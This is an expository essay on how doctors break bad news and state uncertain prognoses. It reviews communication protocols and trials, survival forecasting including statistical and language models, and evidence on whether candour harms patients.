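Ask-tell-ask simplifies the protocol to three repeated steps. The doctor asks what the patient knows or wants to know, tells him one thing, and asks what he made of it. The method is easy to remember and works for a two-minute conversation in a corridor, but it has no step for emotion, so a doctor who follows it literally might respond to a crying patient by giving him more information.

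NURSE expands the emotions step. The letters stand for five kinds of reply, which a doctor might use with this man as follows.

| Reply | What the doctor might say |
|---|---|
| Naming | "It sounds as if you're worried about missing the birth." |
| Understanding | "I can see why that's the first thing you thought of." |
| Respecting | "You've put up with a lot of pain before coming in." |
| Supporting | "I'll be your doctor all the way through this." |
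| Exploring | "Tell me what worries you most about ringing your daughter." |

The supporting reply is a promise, and she should say it only if she can keep it.

Maiko Fujimori and her colleagues in Japan built SHARE from surveys of what cancer patients wanted. According to Stovall (2015), in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*, the letters stand for a supportive environment, how the doctor delivers the news, additional information the patient would like, and reassurance and emotional support. The doctor attends to all four throughout the conversation rather than in sequence. A doctor trained in SPIKES would recognize most of the content. The main difference is that SHARE started with patients' preferences, whereas most earlier guidelines started with a consensus of professionals. SHARE also has no letter for the invitation, though a doctor would usually need to find out what additional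 information a patient wants before providing it.

The Serious Illness Conversation Guide is instead for patients who already know they are seriously ill. The ASCO Post's *More, Earlier, and Better Goals-of-Care Conversations at the End of Life* describes it as seven open-ended questions. The clinician asks what the patient understands and how much he wants to know, and tells him what she expects to happen. Most of the questions are about what matters most to him if his health gets worse, what frightens him, and how much treatment he would put up with for the chance of more time.

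Clinicians choose patients for this conversation by asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. In two British hospitals described in *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, the clinician then gives the patient an information sheet and an invitation to talk at the next appointment, which is a 30-minute double slot. The patient can bring someone or decline. The invitation comes weeks before the conversation, when it is easier to refuse than at the appointment itself.

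### Do patients benefit from the training?

The first evidence for SPIKES was that doctors felt more confident after learning it. Baile and colleagues taught it in workshops at their cancer centre in Houston, partly through role play, and gave participants a questionnaire before and after. Confidence rose significantly on 13 of 16 skills among trainee specialists and on 15 of 16 among senior doctors. The study had no comparison group, and people usually feel better at something they have just practised. Stovall cites a 2009 review that found 41 studies testing ways to improve how clinicians break bad news about cancer, only four of which measured an outcome for patients.

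Training changes what doctors do with actors. Bosshard and colleagues had 221 Swiss medical students tell an actor playing a pregnant woman that her baby had Down's syndrome. All of them had read about SPIKES beforehand, and half had also watched a ten-minute video of an expert using it. Raters scored what the students said on a five-point scale, giving 3.56 to those who saw the video and 3.20 to the others. In *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education*, a trial with 149 hospital residents, those who had a workshop and an offer of bedside coaching showed 33% more of the skills on a checklist. But the Swiss raters scored how well students followed the steps of SPIKES, so a high score shows that a student learned the protocol but doesn't show whether it helps patients.

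The largest early trial with real patients had a discouraging result. Randy Curtis and his colleagues randomly assigned 472 trainees at two American universities to either eight sessions of practice with simulated patients or their usual education. According to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, each session lasted four hours and most of the trainees were in their first years as doctors. Patients later rated the trained group's communication 6.5 out of 10 on average and the other group's 6.3, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained group's patients also reported more symptoms of depression, averaging 10.0 on a scale that runs to 24, compared with 8.8 for the other group's patients. Statistical adjustment widened that gap to 2.2 points.

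It is unclear how to interpret the depression scores. The trained doctors may have talked about dying more often, and their patients may have been sadder because they understood more. Or the doctors, as beginners, may have used their new phrases clumsily. Fewer than half of the patients returned the questionnaire, which adds to the doubt. Still, it is disappointing that patients on average didn't notice an improvement after their doctors had 32 hours of training.

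The trial of SHARE found nearly the opposite. Fujimori's team invited 153 cancer doctors at two Japanese hospitals, and 30 agreed. Half of them went to a two-day workshop, where they practised telling patients about advanced cancer, a recurrence and the end of treatment, according to The ASCO Post's *Oncologist Communication Skills Training Program Effective for Both Oncologists and Patients*. Across both stages of the trial, 1,192 patients filled in questionnaires. Those who saw the trained doctors were less depressed afterwards and trusted their doctor more, but they were no less anxious and no more satisfied with how the doctor had communicated.

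Stovall reports that Gyawali and colleagues criticized this trial for surveying every eligible patient, including those who had come to hear good news. Random assignment should spread the good news evenly, but with only 15 doctors in each group, one group could have had more of it by chance. The doctors had also volunteered, while four-fifths of their colleagues had not. Both trials may still be right. Specialists with their own patients may benefit more from such training than first-year doctors, and SHARE was based on the wishes of Japanese patients like those in the trial.

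Researchers tested the Serious Illness Conversation Guide at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, with 91 clinicians and 278 patients who had advanced cancer. A typical conversation using the Guide took only 19 minutes. *Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology* (2019) reports no difference in the two main outcomes, care that matched patients' goals and how peaceful patients felt near the end of life. But the researchers could assess these in only 64 patients, so they could have missed a real benefit. At 14 weeks, 5% of the patients whose clinicians had the Guide had moderate or severe anxiety, compared with 10% of the others, and 11% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression, compared with 21%. The difference in anxiety lasted to 24 weeks, but the difference in depression did not. These were secondary outcomes, and a trial that measures many of them will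 often find one or two differences by chance. Still, the results count against the fear that such conversations leave patients more distressed.

The Guide clearly changed what clinicians did. In *Evaluating an Intervention to Improve Communication between Oncology Clinicians and Patients*, Paladino, Bernacki and colleagues examined the records of the 161 patients who died during the same trial. Clinicians with the Guide had recorded a conversation about serious illness with 96% of their patients, compared with 79% in the other group. The first conversation typically took place 143 days before death, compared with 71 days in the other group. Their records also covered the prognosis or the patient's understanding of the illness about twice as often. In *Patient and clinician experience of a serious illness conversation guide in oncology*, 79% of 118 patients who had the conversation thought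 it worthwhile, and 56% felt closer to their clinician.

More recent trials have had similar results. ACP PEACE covered 13,800 older patients with advanced cancer at 29 clinics. Clinicians learned to deliver serious news and respond to emotion, and patients watched a video about their choices. NIH Collaboratory's *Video Decision Aid and Clinician Communication Training Boost Advance Care Planning* (2025) reports that more patients had a recorded conversation about their goals. Records of palliative care, hospice or limits on life-sustaining treatment did not increase significantly.

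*Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested a structured conversation that trained nurses held with seriously ill patients, either in three Boston emergency departments or within a week of their visit. The study enrolled 141 patients. After six months, doctors had recorded the wishes of 31% of the patients who were offered the conversation and 13% of the rest. But at one month, the two groups reported almost the same level of engagement in planning their care.

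PRIM-ER, a much larger trial, trained the staff of 29 American emergency departments in palliative care, including how to talk to seriously ill older patients. Consultant360 reports that it covered 98,922 visits. Hospitals admitted 64% of these patients before the training and 61% after it, but after adjustment the training made no difference to admissions. It also made no difference to hospice use or survival. Admission rates are an indirect measure of how well doctors break bad news, because a patient who hears it from a kind and skilful doctor may still need hospital care.

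Reminders can achieve some of what training does. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* describes a trial in which Christopher Manz and his colleagues assigned 1,051 patients starting treatment for cancers with a poor prognosis to one of four groups. Without reminders, 10.7% of patients had a conversation about their priorities recorded in the proper place within 60 days. An email to the clinician and a letter to the patient together raised this to 17.3%, but the letter alone had no effect. A computer search of the clinicians' notes found more conversations, but still for only about a third of the patients who got both reminders.

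The trials show that clinicians can learn these skills, and that programmes which include tools or reminders often lead to more conversations. Better skills alone may not have that effect. In *Effects of a communication intervention randomized controlled trial to enable goals-of-care discussions* (2020), coaches made cancer doctors better at drawing out what patients valued, but the doctors didn't go on to have more or better discussions of patients' goals. There is less evidence that patients feel better, and it is mixed.

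### News by telephone

Experts long advised doctors to break bad news in person whenever they could. A doctor on the phone can't see the patient's face, offer a tissue or know who else is in the room. If the setting step matters as much as the protocols imply, patients who get the news by phone should do worse.

A review of the literature up to October 2022 found eleven studies, four of them randomised trials, that compared breaking bad news in person and by telephone. The pooled results showed no significant difference in anxiety, depression or symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The pooled difference in anxiety was a tenth of a standard deviation, which is very small. On satisfaction, three studies favoured telling people in person, two favoured the telephone, and three found no difference.

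This evidence for using the telephone is weaker than it sounds. The pooled figures for anxiety and depression come from fewer than 300 people each, and the margin of error for depression is wide enough that the telephone could be moderately worse. In one trial, people who learned by telephone that they had a raised genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease did somewhat worse on depression and stress symptoms after a year, though their average depression score stayed well below the level that would worry a doctor. Much of the evidence on distress concerns genetic risks, and none of the trials tested telling people they would die soon. The callers in the studies of distress were also genetic counsellors or doctors trained in communication.

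Patients also differ in whether they prefer to hear the news in person or by telephone. In an American trial, nearly 20% of the people invited refused to take part because they wanted to hear in person. In a Danish trial, 151 people refused to be assigned at random, and 105 of them chose the telephone. Some people would rather get the news at home today than wait a week and then have to drive back from the hospital. A doctor can ask about this too when she orders the test.

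### Scripts, expert opinion and single conversations

Critics of the protocols worry that the steps become a script. A doctor who is thinking about which step comes next may not notice that the patient has started to cry, and a patient who hears "I wish the news were better" from three doctors in a month will stop believing it. Baile and colleagues anticipated this worry and wrote that not every conversation needs every step, and that the doctor should follow the patient's understanding and wishes rather than "a rigid recipe". The doctor in the example had to give a warning before she sat down, because the patient asked.

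The case for a script is strongest for beginners. Bosshard and colleagues think that watching an expert perform the steps helps students recall the whole sequence as one unit, which leaves them more attention for the patient. They also say that a consultation works best when doctor and patient build a shared understanding as they go. These ideas seem compatible, since students can learn the steps first and then learn to respond to the patient. But if teachers mark students on whether they completed six steps, some may just recite them.

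Another complaint is that the protocols rest on expert opinion. Baile and colleagues conceded that SPIKES was "not completely derived from empirical data", and eighteen years later Berkey and colleagues wrote that such guidelines "are not considered evidence-based". Later trials have mostly tested whole training programmes, so they can't show whether individual steps, such as giving a warning or sitting down, help. They also compared trained clinicians with colleagues who had learned in the usual way, rather than with clinicians who had no method, so they may understate the benefit of using a method.

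Some of the steps, however, don't depend on such evidence. A doctor asks how much the patient wants to know because that is the patient's decision, which would be a good reason to ask even if it had no effect on the patient's mood. The doctor also checks that the patient knows the chemotherapy won't cure him, because he can't properly consent to it otherwise. The warning and the seating, by contrast, are guesses about what makes bad news easier to hear, and a doctor should drop them if they don't help.

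The last criticism is that SPIKES treats telling as a single event. The man will have more scans and more bad news, and he will probably remember only part of today's conversation. Bumb and colleagues point out that patients and families often turn to a nurse afterwards to explain the news or even break it again. Newer methods allow for conversations that continue through an illness. In REMAP, for example, the doctor explains how the situation has changed, expects emotion, finds out what the patient now hopes for, and proposes a plan that fits.

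A doctor can use SPIKES again each time there is bad news, and its last step covers what happens next. Using it this way assumes that the patient hears each piece of news from a doctor first. McCollom and Tsang point out that electronic records can now release results to patients automatically, so some patients read bad news alone before they have spoken to their specialist. By then it is too late for the doctor to choose a setting or give a warning. Before the next scan, the doctor can still ask whether the patient wants to see the report as soon as it appears or wait and go through it together.

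## How can an uncertain prognosis be stated honestly?

A man with pancreatic cancer asks his doctor how long he has to live. She has an estimate in mind, but it may be mistaken, or she may tell him something other than what she thinks.

### The forecast in the doctor's head

The best-known study of the first error is *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), by Christakis and Lamont. They telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five Chicago hospice programmes, asked how long each patient would live, and followed 468 patients until they died. Half the patients died within 24 days. They counted a forecast as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. By this measure, 20% of the forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

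If a patient's chance of dying is the same every month, even a doctor who knew the exact median survival time would pass this test only 23% of the time, so the Chicago doctors' 20% is not as bad as it sounds. But her errors would be fairly evenly split, with 37% of her predictions too optimistic and 40% too pessimistic. The Chicago doctors' main failing was that most of their errors were too optimistic.

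Christakis and Lamont also report that the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This figure averages each patient's ratio of forecast to actual survival, so a few quick deaths can raise it. A patient who dies on day two after a forecast of 60 days contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the median forecast as 77 days, about three times the median survival. In the 17 studies in that review that compared forecast and actual survival times, the errors ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long. Most of the studies found forecasts that were too long, so optimism is common among doctors but not universal.

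Cancer specialists in Sydney did better with patients at an earlier stage. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) collected oncologists' survival forecasts for 102 people with incurable cancer soon after their first consultation. Half of the patients lived at least as long as predicted. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that things happened about as often as the doctors expected, but they were imprecise, since only 5% of the patients died within a month of the predicted time.

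The Sydney oncologists recorded forecasts for only half of the eligible patients, perhaps those whose survival was easier to predict. They also estimated how long half of a group of similar patients would live, whereas the Chicago doctors estimated how long "this patient" had to live. Thinking about a group may make it easier for doctors to set aside their hopes for their own patient.

A British study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), gives this idea some support. Doctors and nurses made predictions about 1,833 people with advanced cancer. When a doctor and a nurse agreed on whether a patient would live for days, weeks or months, they were right 62% of the time, and 72% of their mistakes overestimated survival. But when the doctors estimated each patient's chance of living 60 days, their estimates averaged 43.1%, and 43.2% of the patients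 lived that long. An accurate average can hide many individual errors, so this is only a hint that doctors are less hopeful when they think in probabilities.

Knowing a patient well doesn't seem to make a doctor's forecast more accurate. In the Chicago study, the longer a doctor had known a patient, the more likely the forecast was to be wrong. Julia Smith, a hospice medical director, described such a case in a commentary published with the study. A woman she was treating for advanced breast cancer came into hospital with bleeding from the stomach. Smith was optimistic and didn't bring up resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten her. That night the woman went into shock, and doctors put a tube into her airway and moved her to intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry. Smith thought that her wish to be optimistic had prolonged the woman's dying.

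### The forecast the patient hears

Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, measured the second error among the cancer patients in the same hospices. They asked each doctor for a private forecast and, 20 questions later, what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on an estimate. Among the 300 patients for whom they had both answers, doctors would have given their real forecast to 37%, no estimate to 23%, and a different estimate to 40%. Of the different estimates, 70% were longer than the doctor's real forecast.

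The doctors' median private forecast was 75 days, and the median forecast they would have told patients was 90. The patients' median survival was 26 days. So most of the gap between what these patients would have heard and how long they lived came from sincere mistakes, and deliberate shading added about two weeks. The situation was hypothetical, and some doctors may have forgotten their first answer, although forgetting alone wouldn't explain why the changes were mostly in one direction.

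For 12% of the patients, doctors would have given a shorter survival estimate than the one they believed. Lamont and Christakis suggest that experienced doctors may shorten their estimates because they know they tend to be too hopeful. But a gloomy forecast also protects the doctor, because a patient who outlives it is unlikely to complain. The American code of 1847 warned against gloomy forecasts for a similar reason.

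Shading is also common outside hospices. Lisa Iezzoni and her colleagues surveyed 1,891 American doctors in seven specialties in 2009. More than 55% said they often or sometimes described a prognosis more positively than the facts warranted, according to I.M. Matters' *Not all doctors fully disclose errors, pharma ties, bad prognoses, survey finds* (2012). Only 11% said they had told a patient something untrue in the past year, according to O'Reilly's *Some doctors shield whole truth from patients, survey shows* (2012). So at least 44% admitted to describing a prognosis too positively but not to telling a patient something untrue. Many of them presumably saw a rosy description as a matter of emphasis, which makes it a misleading truth, like telling a man with heart failure that he has a bit of fluid on the lungs.

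The survey covered every kind of illness, so it doesn't show how often doctors do this with the dying. Iezzoni thought many of the doctors were trying to be kind. Howard Brody, a medical ethicist, told O'Reilly that the share willing to lie to patients would probably have been higher ten years earlier. The researchers noted that some people would call it clinical wisdom to bend the rules for a particular patient. That seems a good defence of choosing what to say first and how gently to say it, but a weaker defence of changing the forecast, because the patient will make plans based on what he hears.

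### Why one number misleads

Suppose the doctor has made neither error. She correctly believes that half of patients like hers will die within 12 months, and she tells her patient, "About a year." He could still badly misunderstand his situation.

The simplest model of survival assumes a constant death rate. If m is the median, the share of patients still alive after t months is

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

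This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the median as the half-life. With a median of 12 months it gives these figures.

| Months from now | Still alive |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 90% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 24 | 25% |
| 40 | 10% |

When the median survival is 12 months, half of patients live longer than that, and only about 6% die within a month of it on either side. A patient who hears "about a year" may still take it as the date he will die or the longest he can live. Stockler and colleagues mention the patient who says that the last doctor gave him only six months, "but that was a year ago". Survival times also extend further above the median than below it, because they can't be less than zero but a few people live for many years. In this model, the average survival is 17 months.

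If the death rate is constant, someone who is alive after a year has the same outlook as on the first day, with an even chance of living another 12 months.

Real groups of patients differ from this curve. Stockler and colleagues explain that when patients are very similar, few die at first, many die around the middle, and the curve then flattens. When patients are a mixture, the sickest die early, so the curve falls steeply before levelling off. Survival among their own patients fitted a constant death rate surprisingly well, perhaps because the group included many kinds of cancer. The original estimate does not start again for a man whose tumour is visibly growing, because his risk of dying is rising. If a treatment holds the disease back for years in a minority of patients, more patients will be alive years later than the formula predicts.

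Even the phrase "expected to die within 6 months", used in laws on assisted dying, is ambiguous. If it means that death within six months is more likely than not, it covers people with a median survival of up to six months. If it means that about 90% of such people would die within six months, it covers only those with a median survival of about two months, according to *Voluntary assisted dying*, an article on eligibility.

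### From a curve to an answer

Belinda Kiely, Martin Stockler and their colleagues in Sydney recommend giving patients three ranges of survival time instead of a median. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* shows how to read these ranges from a survival curve. The worst case covers the 10% of patients who die soonest, the typical case covers the middle 50%, and the best case covers the 10% who live longest.

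A doctor without a survival curve can estimate the worst, typical and best cases as multiples of her estimated median survival. The worst case is less than a quarter of the median, the typical case is half to double the median, and the best case is three times the median or longer. For a median of 12 months, a 2024 correction by Nahm, Stockler and colleagues gives a worst case of under 3 months, a typical case of 6 to 24 months, and a best case of 36 months or more.

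These multiples come from observed patients and don't quite match the formula. A constant death rate implies that 16% of patients would die within a quarter of the median, while *Voluntary assisted dying* puts the figure in the Sydney group's studies at 5–10%. The observed figure may be lower because oncologists can often recognise when someone is close to death and give that person a shorter forecast. About half the patients lived from half to double their forecast, compared with 46% under the formula, and 5–10% lived more than three times as long as forecast, compared with 12.5%.

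For a patient with a median of 12 months, the doctor might choose among these answers.

| Answer | What is true in it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "About a year." | Half die before then and half after. | It sounds like a date or a limit. |
| "Months, not years." | It conveys that time is short. | Half live past one year, and about a quarter past two. |
| "About half of people in your position live between six months and two years. Up to one in ten die within three months, and up to one in ten live three years or more." | It conveys both the middle and the spread. | It is a lot to take in, and about a third of patients fall between the ranges. |
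| "Nobody can say." | Nobody can name the date. | He can't tell whether to plan for weeks or for decades. |

"Months, not years" works better when the median is shorter. With a median of four months, only about one patient in eight lives past a year. The phrase is also easier to remember than three ranges, and a frightened man may want nothing more. Stockler and colleagues advise doctors to find out first, as in the invitation step, whether the patient wants a rough scale, a length of time or the chance of living to a given date.

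In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022), 33 oncologists gave the three ranges, with a printed summary, to 222 patients who wanted numbers. Of these, 91% found the format helpful, and 77% said the news was the same as or better than they had expected. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear that patients would have found a single figure less helpful. The oncologists' median estimate was 12 months and the patients' median survival was 9, so the ranges may also have been a little optimistic.

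A doctor can also mislead a patient by giving only one end of a range. If he says only that "some people live three years", he has described the best case accurately but left out the worst. The patient needs to hear both ends, or at least to know that he can ask about the other one.

Even clear numbers don't always change what patients believe. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a trial that gave some patients the option of seeing survival statistics. Overall, having that option made no significant difference to how long patients thought they would live. Patients with pancreatic cancer became more realistic, while those with bowel cancer seemed to become less so. The reviewers suggest one reason may be that people with bowel cancer are more likely to have met someone who has lived with it for years.

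### Is uncertainty a reason to say nothing?

Doctors who are unsure of a forecast tend to keep it to themselves. In the 2001 Chicago study, those with less than 50% confidence in their estimate had more than four times the odds of preferring silence to a frank answer. Lamont and Christakis cite earlier research suggesting that confident doctors are no more accurate than unsure ones, so silence doesn't reliably spare patients the least accurate forecasts.

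A doctor who is unsure when her patient will die can still know that he can't be cured and be nearly sure that he won't live ten years. His decisions about chemotherapy and his will don't depend on whether he has five months or fifteen.

Lamont and Christakis themselves raise a better argument for silence when they ask what good it does to encourage doctors to share forecasts that are wrong. Giving a range only partly answers this, because the range may be centred in the wrong place. In their 2000 study, 55% of the patients died before half of their forecast time had passed, so if the doctors had quoted a typical range of half to double the forecast, most of their patients would have died before the range began.

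This seems like a reason to improve the forecast before giving it. Christakis and Lamont recommend a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less attached to the patient. Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who had studied such forecasts in the 1970s, calculated that halving every prediction in their study would have made the predictions slightly more accurate. If the doctor still doesn't trust her estimate, she can say "weeks to months" and explain what would make her revise it.

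A doctor can honestly say that she doesn't know, unless she knows more than she admits. Kathryn Taylor observed doctors who exaggerated their uncertainty to soften a cancer diagnosis. The Chicago doctors could give researchers a forecast for 96.5% of their patients, including most of those to whom they would have given no estimate. A fair test is whether the doctor would say the same thing to a colleague. "It could be three months or two years, and I can't tell which" passes if that is what she thinks. She would be unlikely to tell another oncologist who asked about the case that "everyone is different", which is true of patients with any illness.

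### Can a model do better?

Researchers have built many tools to replace or correct the doctor's guess, and they often rate these tools by how well they rank patients. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means always picking out which of two patients will live longer. *Prognostic models for survival predictions in advanced cancer patients* (Fung, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of bedside scores, which combine facts such as how active the patient is and how well he is eating. For predicting survival to 30 days, the best of the three most studied scores reached 0.76 and another reached 0.68. Every included study had a high risk of bias.

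A model can rank patients correctly by survival and still give a bad answer to "How long have I got?" If it cut every patient's predicted survival in half, the order would stay the same. Calibration matters more for that question, and it is easy to lose when a model moves to a new hospital. Other measures of performance can also change with the patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Outcomes in Spinal Metastasis*, a 2025 review, reports that one algorithm for cancer that has spread to the spine scored anywhere from 0.70 to 0.87 at predicting one-year survival, depending on which patients it was tested on.

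More complicated models don't always predict survival better. In *A Multimodal Dataset for Survival Prediction in Resected Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026), a simple regression on seven clinical facts ranked patients better than a deep neural network, scoring 0.649 against 0.599. Surgeons had removed these patients' tumours, so their outlook was better than the man's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACSurv*, trained a language model to compare patients with one another. It averaged 0.722 over six cancers, the best of the methods they tested, but still put more than one pair of patients in four in the wrong order.

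General-purpose language models can now forecast survival without special training. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol written descriptions of patients with five kinds of cancer and compared its forecasts with those of statistical models trained on the same hospitals' records. For pancreatic cancer at one group of hospitals, the language model was wrong by 2.9 years on average and the trained model by 2.8. For lung cancer, both were off by more than two years. A few long survivors probably raise these averages, but errors this large make it unwise to treat either model's forecast as a date of death.

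GPT-5.6-Sol was worse than the trained models at ranking patients in every cancer, and its stated probabilities were often poorly calibrated. It also tended to underestimate survival over longer periods, whereas the Chicago doctors overestimated survival. *Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (2026), a smaller comparison, found that oncologists, a clinical score and ChatGPT's version of that score were all only modestly accurate. The scores were more accurate for patients who lived less than six months, and the oncologists were more accurate for those who lived more than a year.

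Doctors may predict survival best with a model's help. *FaceAge*, a project that estimates a person's biological age from a photograph of the face, reports that its estimates improved doctors' survival predictions for patients with incurable cancer. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 American oncologists read about three imaginary patients with lung cancer. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, from 55%, after they saw an algorithm's forecast. But the algorithm was imaginary too, and where it gave a survival time, the researchers had centred it on the answer they counted as correct. The trial therefore shows that oncologists will adopt an algorithm's forecast, presumably even a wrong one. They were hardly more likely to recommend palliative care after changing their forecasts.

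Few prognostic models are ready for doctors to rely on. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (Medlock, Vivat and colleagues, 2026) found 77 models for predicting death within a year. Researchers had tested 35 of these on patients whose data was not used to build them, but had not tested whether using any of the models improved care. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that about one in six had reached clinical use or testing. Only eight fully checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups of people.

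### What a group can show about one person

Every forecast of this kind describes a group, and a patient may object that he isn't a statistic. He is partly right, because he belongs to many groups with different survival curves. A man whose pancreatic cancer has spread may also be 62, have lost weight and still walk to the shops.

A prognosis can depend heavily on which group of patients it is based on. PREDICT is a calculator that estimates survival for women with breast cancer. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* compares its forecasts with what happened to older patients. For women with no other illnesses, the predicted five-year survival was within one percentage point of the actual rate. For women with five or more other illnesses, it was 34 points too high, and only about half as many survived as predicted. A doctor who gave one of those women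 the calculator's figure would give her a prognosis that fits healthier women.

The doctor should start from the patients most like her own and then adjust for what she knows about him, such as how fast the disease is moving. If she keeps narrowing the group, it will eventually contain only him, and she will have no data. Stockler and colleagues found that an oncologist's careful estimate still left more than half of the variation in survival unexplained, and they suspect that some of it is unpredictable.

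A group forecast is still useful for his decisions. Suppose it is January, his grandchild is due in three months, and the doctor thinks half of patients like him live at least six months. At a constant death rate, about 71% of them would be alive in April. She could tell him, "I think it's more likely than not that you'll be here when the baby comes, but I'm not sure, and I'm less sure you'll be well enough to travel." Neither outcome would prove her wrong, but he can use the forecast to plan, for example by asking his daughter to visit in February instead of waiting for spring. If the next scan shows that the cancer has grown, the doctor can tell him that the odds have changed.

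## Does candour harm patients, and do they reward it?

The American code of 1847 warned that giving a patient odds like these could shorten his life. For a long time the evidence for that warning was stories like Holmes's about his patient with tuberculosis. Researchers have since counted deaths and measured distress in large groups, but like Holmes, they find it hard to separate the effects of the news from those of the disease, because the people who hear the worst news are usually the sickest.

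The ideal experiment would tell the truth to a randomly chosen half of a group of dying patients and deceive the rest. No ethics committee would approve it, and every study so far falls short of it in some way.

### Deaths just after a diagnosis

The most worrying figures come from *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (2012), which used data on 6,073,240 Swedes from 1991 to 2006. In the first week after a cancer diagnosis, patients were 12.6 times as likely to kill themselves as people without cancer, and 5.6 times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease. Both risks then fell quickly. Over the whole first year, patients' risk of suicide was 3.1 times that of people without cancer.

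Suicide was still very rare. The 12.6 figure is based on 29 suicides in the first week over sixteen years of data, or about one patient in 20,000. Cardiovascular deaths were far more common, at 1,318 in the first week, or roughly one patient in 450.

At these rates, a single doctor can learn little from experience about whether the news leads to suicide. Hoerr, the Cleveland surgeon, knew of no suicide caused by telling any of his thousand or so cancer patients. But at the Swedish rate, fewer than one in a thousand patients would die by suicide in the first year, so he would probably have seen none even if the news did sometimes lead to suicide.

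The Swedish study doesn't separate the effects of being told about cancer from the effects of the illness, because both tend to occur in the same week. A newly diagnosed patient has often gone to hospital with pain or bleeding, and may be having an operation. Cancer also makes blood clot more easily, which can cause a stroke even in a patient who doesn't know they have cancer. Doctors find some cancers while investigating a failing heart, and in those cases the heart disease came before the diagnosis.

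The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing each patient who died with the same patient at an earlier time. That rules out lasting differences between people, such as a history of depression or decades of smoking. It doesn't rule out other things that changed around the time of diagnosis, including the illness itself, which had usually been getting worse. The risks were highest for cancers with a poor prognosis, but that could reflect either the worse news or the worse disease.

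*Immediate risk of suicide and cardiovascular death after a prostate cancer diagnosis* (Fang, 2010), an American study, offers a slightly better test. The PSA blood test, which became widespread in the early 1990s, finds many prostate cancers in men who feel well. The study found a rise in suicide after diagnosis in the years before widespread testing, but not from 1993 to 2004. Men in the later period were still hearing the word "cancer", so the word alone doesn't seem to have been enough to raise the suicide rate. But their prognosis was also better, so the news was less bad. Deaths from cardiovascular disease in the first month after diagnosis were 3.2 times the expected number among men whose cancer had spread, and 1.6 times among the others.

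Newer figures come from a Japanese national register of 1,070,876 people diagnosed with cancer in 2016. According to *Suicide, other externally caused injuries, and cardiovascular disease within 2 years after cancer diagnosis*, suicide was 4.4 times as common as in the general population in the first month after diagnosis, and cardiovascular death was 2.4 times as common. In the second year, the ratios were 1.3 and 1.1. Deaths from other injuries also more than doubled in the first month. Some may have been unrecognised suicides, and others may have been falls by people weak from illness.

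A cancer diagnosis probably drives a few people to suicide. A blood clot can't explain those deaths, although pain might explain some of them. The evidence that shock stops the heart is weaker, because the cancer itself may explain many of those deaths. Neither finding shows that concealment would save lives, because patients who aren't told may still find out. The figures do support watching patients closely in the first weeks, which doctors can do only if they and their patients can talk about what is wrong.

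### Disclosure by lot

In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) assigned bad news at random, using news that people can live without knowing. The APOE gene comes in several forms, one of which, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with the disease, and took blood from all of them. They told 111, chosen at random, which forms they carried. The other 51 learned only the general risk for people with an affected parent.

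This design separates the effect of being told from the effect of being at risk. Participants were randomly assigned to learn their result or not, so carriers should have been about as common in both groups, and nobody in either group was ill. If the people who learned their result had become more distressed than the others, the knowledge would have been the likely cause.

Over the following year, anxiety averaged 4.5 in the group that knew and 4.4 in the group that didn't, on a scale that runs to 63. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7, on a scale that runs to 60.

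An average like this could hide harm, because relief among people with good news might cancel out distress among those with bad news. So the researchers looked separately at the 53 people who learned that they carried ε4. Their anxiety and depression were also close to those of the people who hadn't been told their results. On a third scale, which runs to 75 and measures distress about the test itself, the carriers scored 9.4 after six weeks, against 6.7 for those who hadn't been told. By six months the scores were 8.6 and 8.9. The early gap could be chance, but one would also expect bad news to cause a few weeks of mild distress.

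Thirteen people had scores high enough for the researchers to check on them, and all thirteen blamed something else, such as a sick relative or stress at work. Still, six of them were carriers, and two of those six had inherited ε4 from both parents, the highest-risk result. Only three people in the trial had that result, far too few to draw a conclusion from.

Withholding the result annoyed some people, and 16% of those who weren't told theirs dropped out, compared with 5% of those who were.

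These results can't be carried straight over to the man with pancreatic cancer. The volunteers had asked for the information, and had sat through a 90-minute class and a private session with a genetic counsellor before giving blood. The researchers had also turned away people who were already very anxious or depressed. The volunteers learned of a risk that might come true in twenty or thirty years, or never. Green and colleagues say the results might have been different without the counselling.

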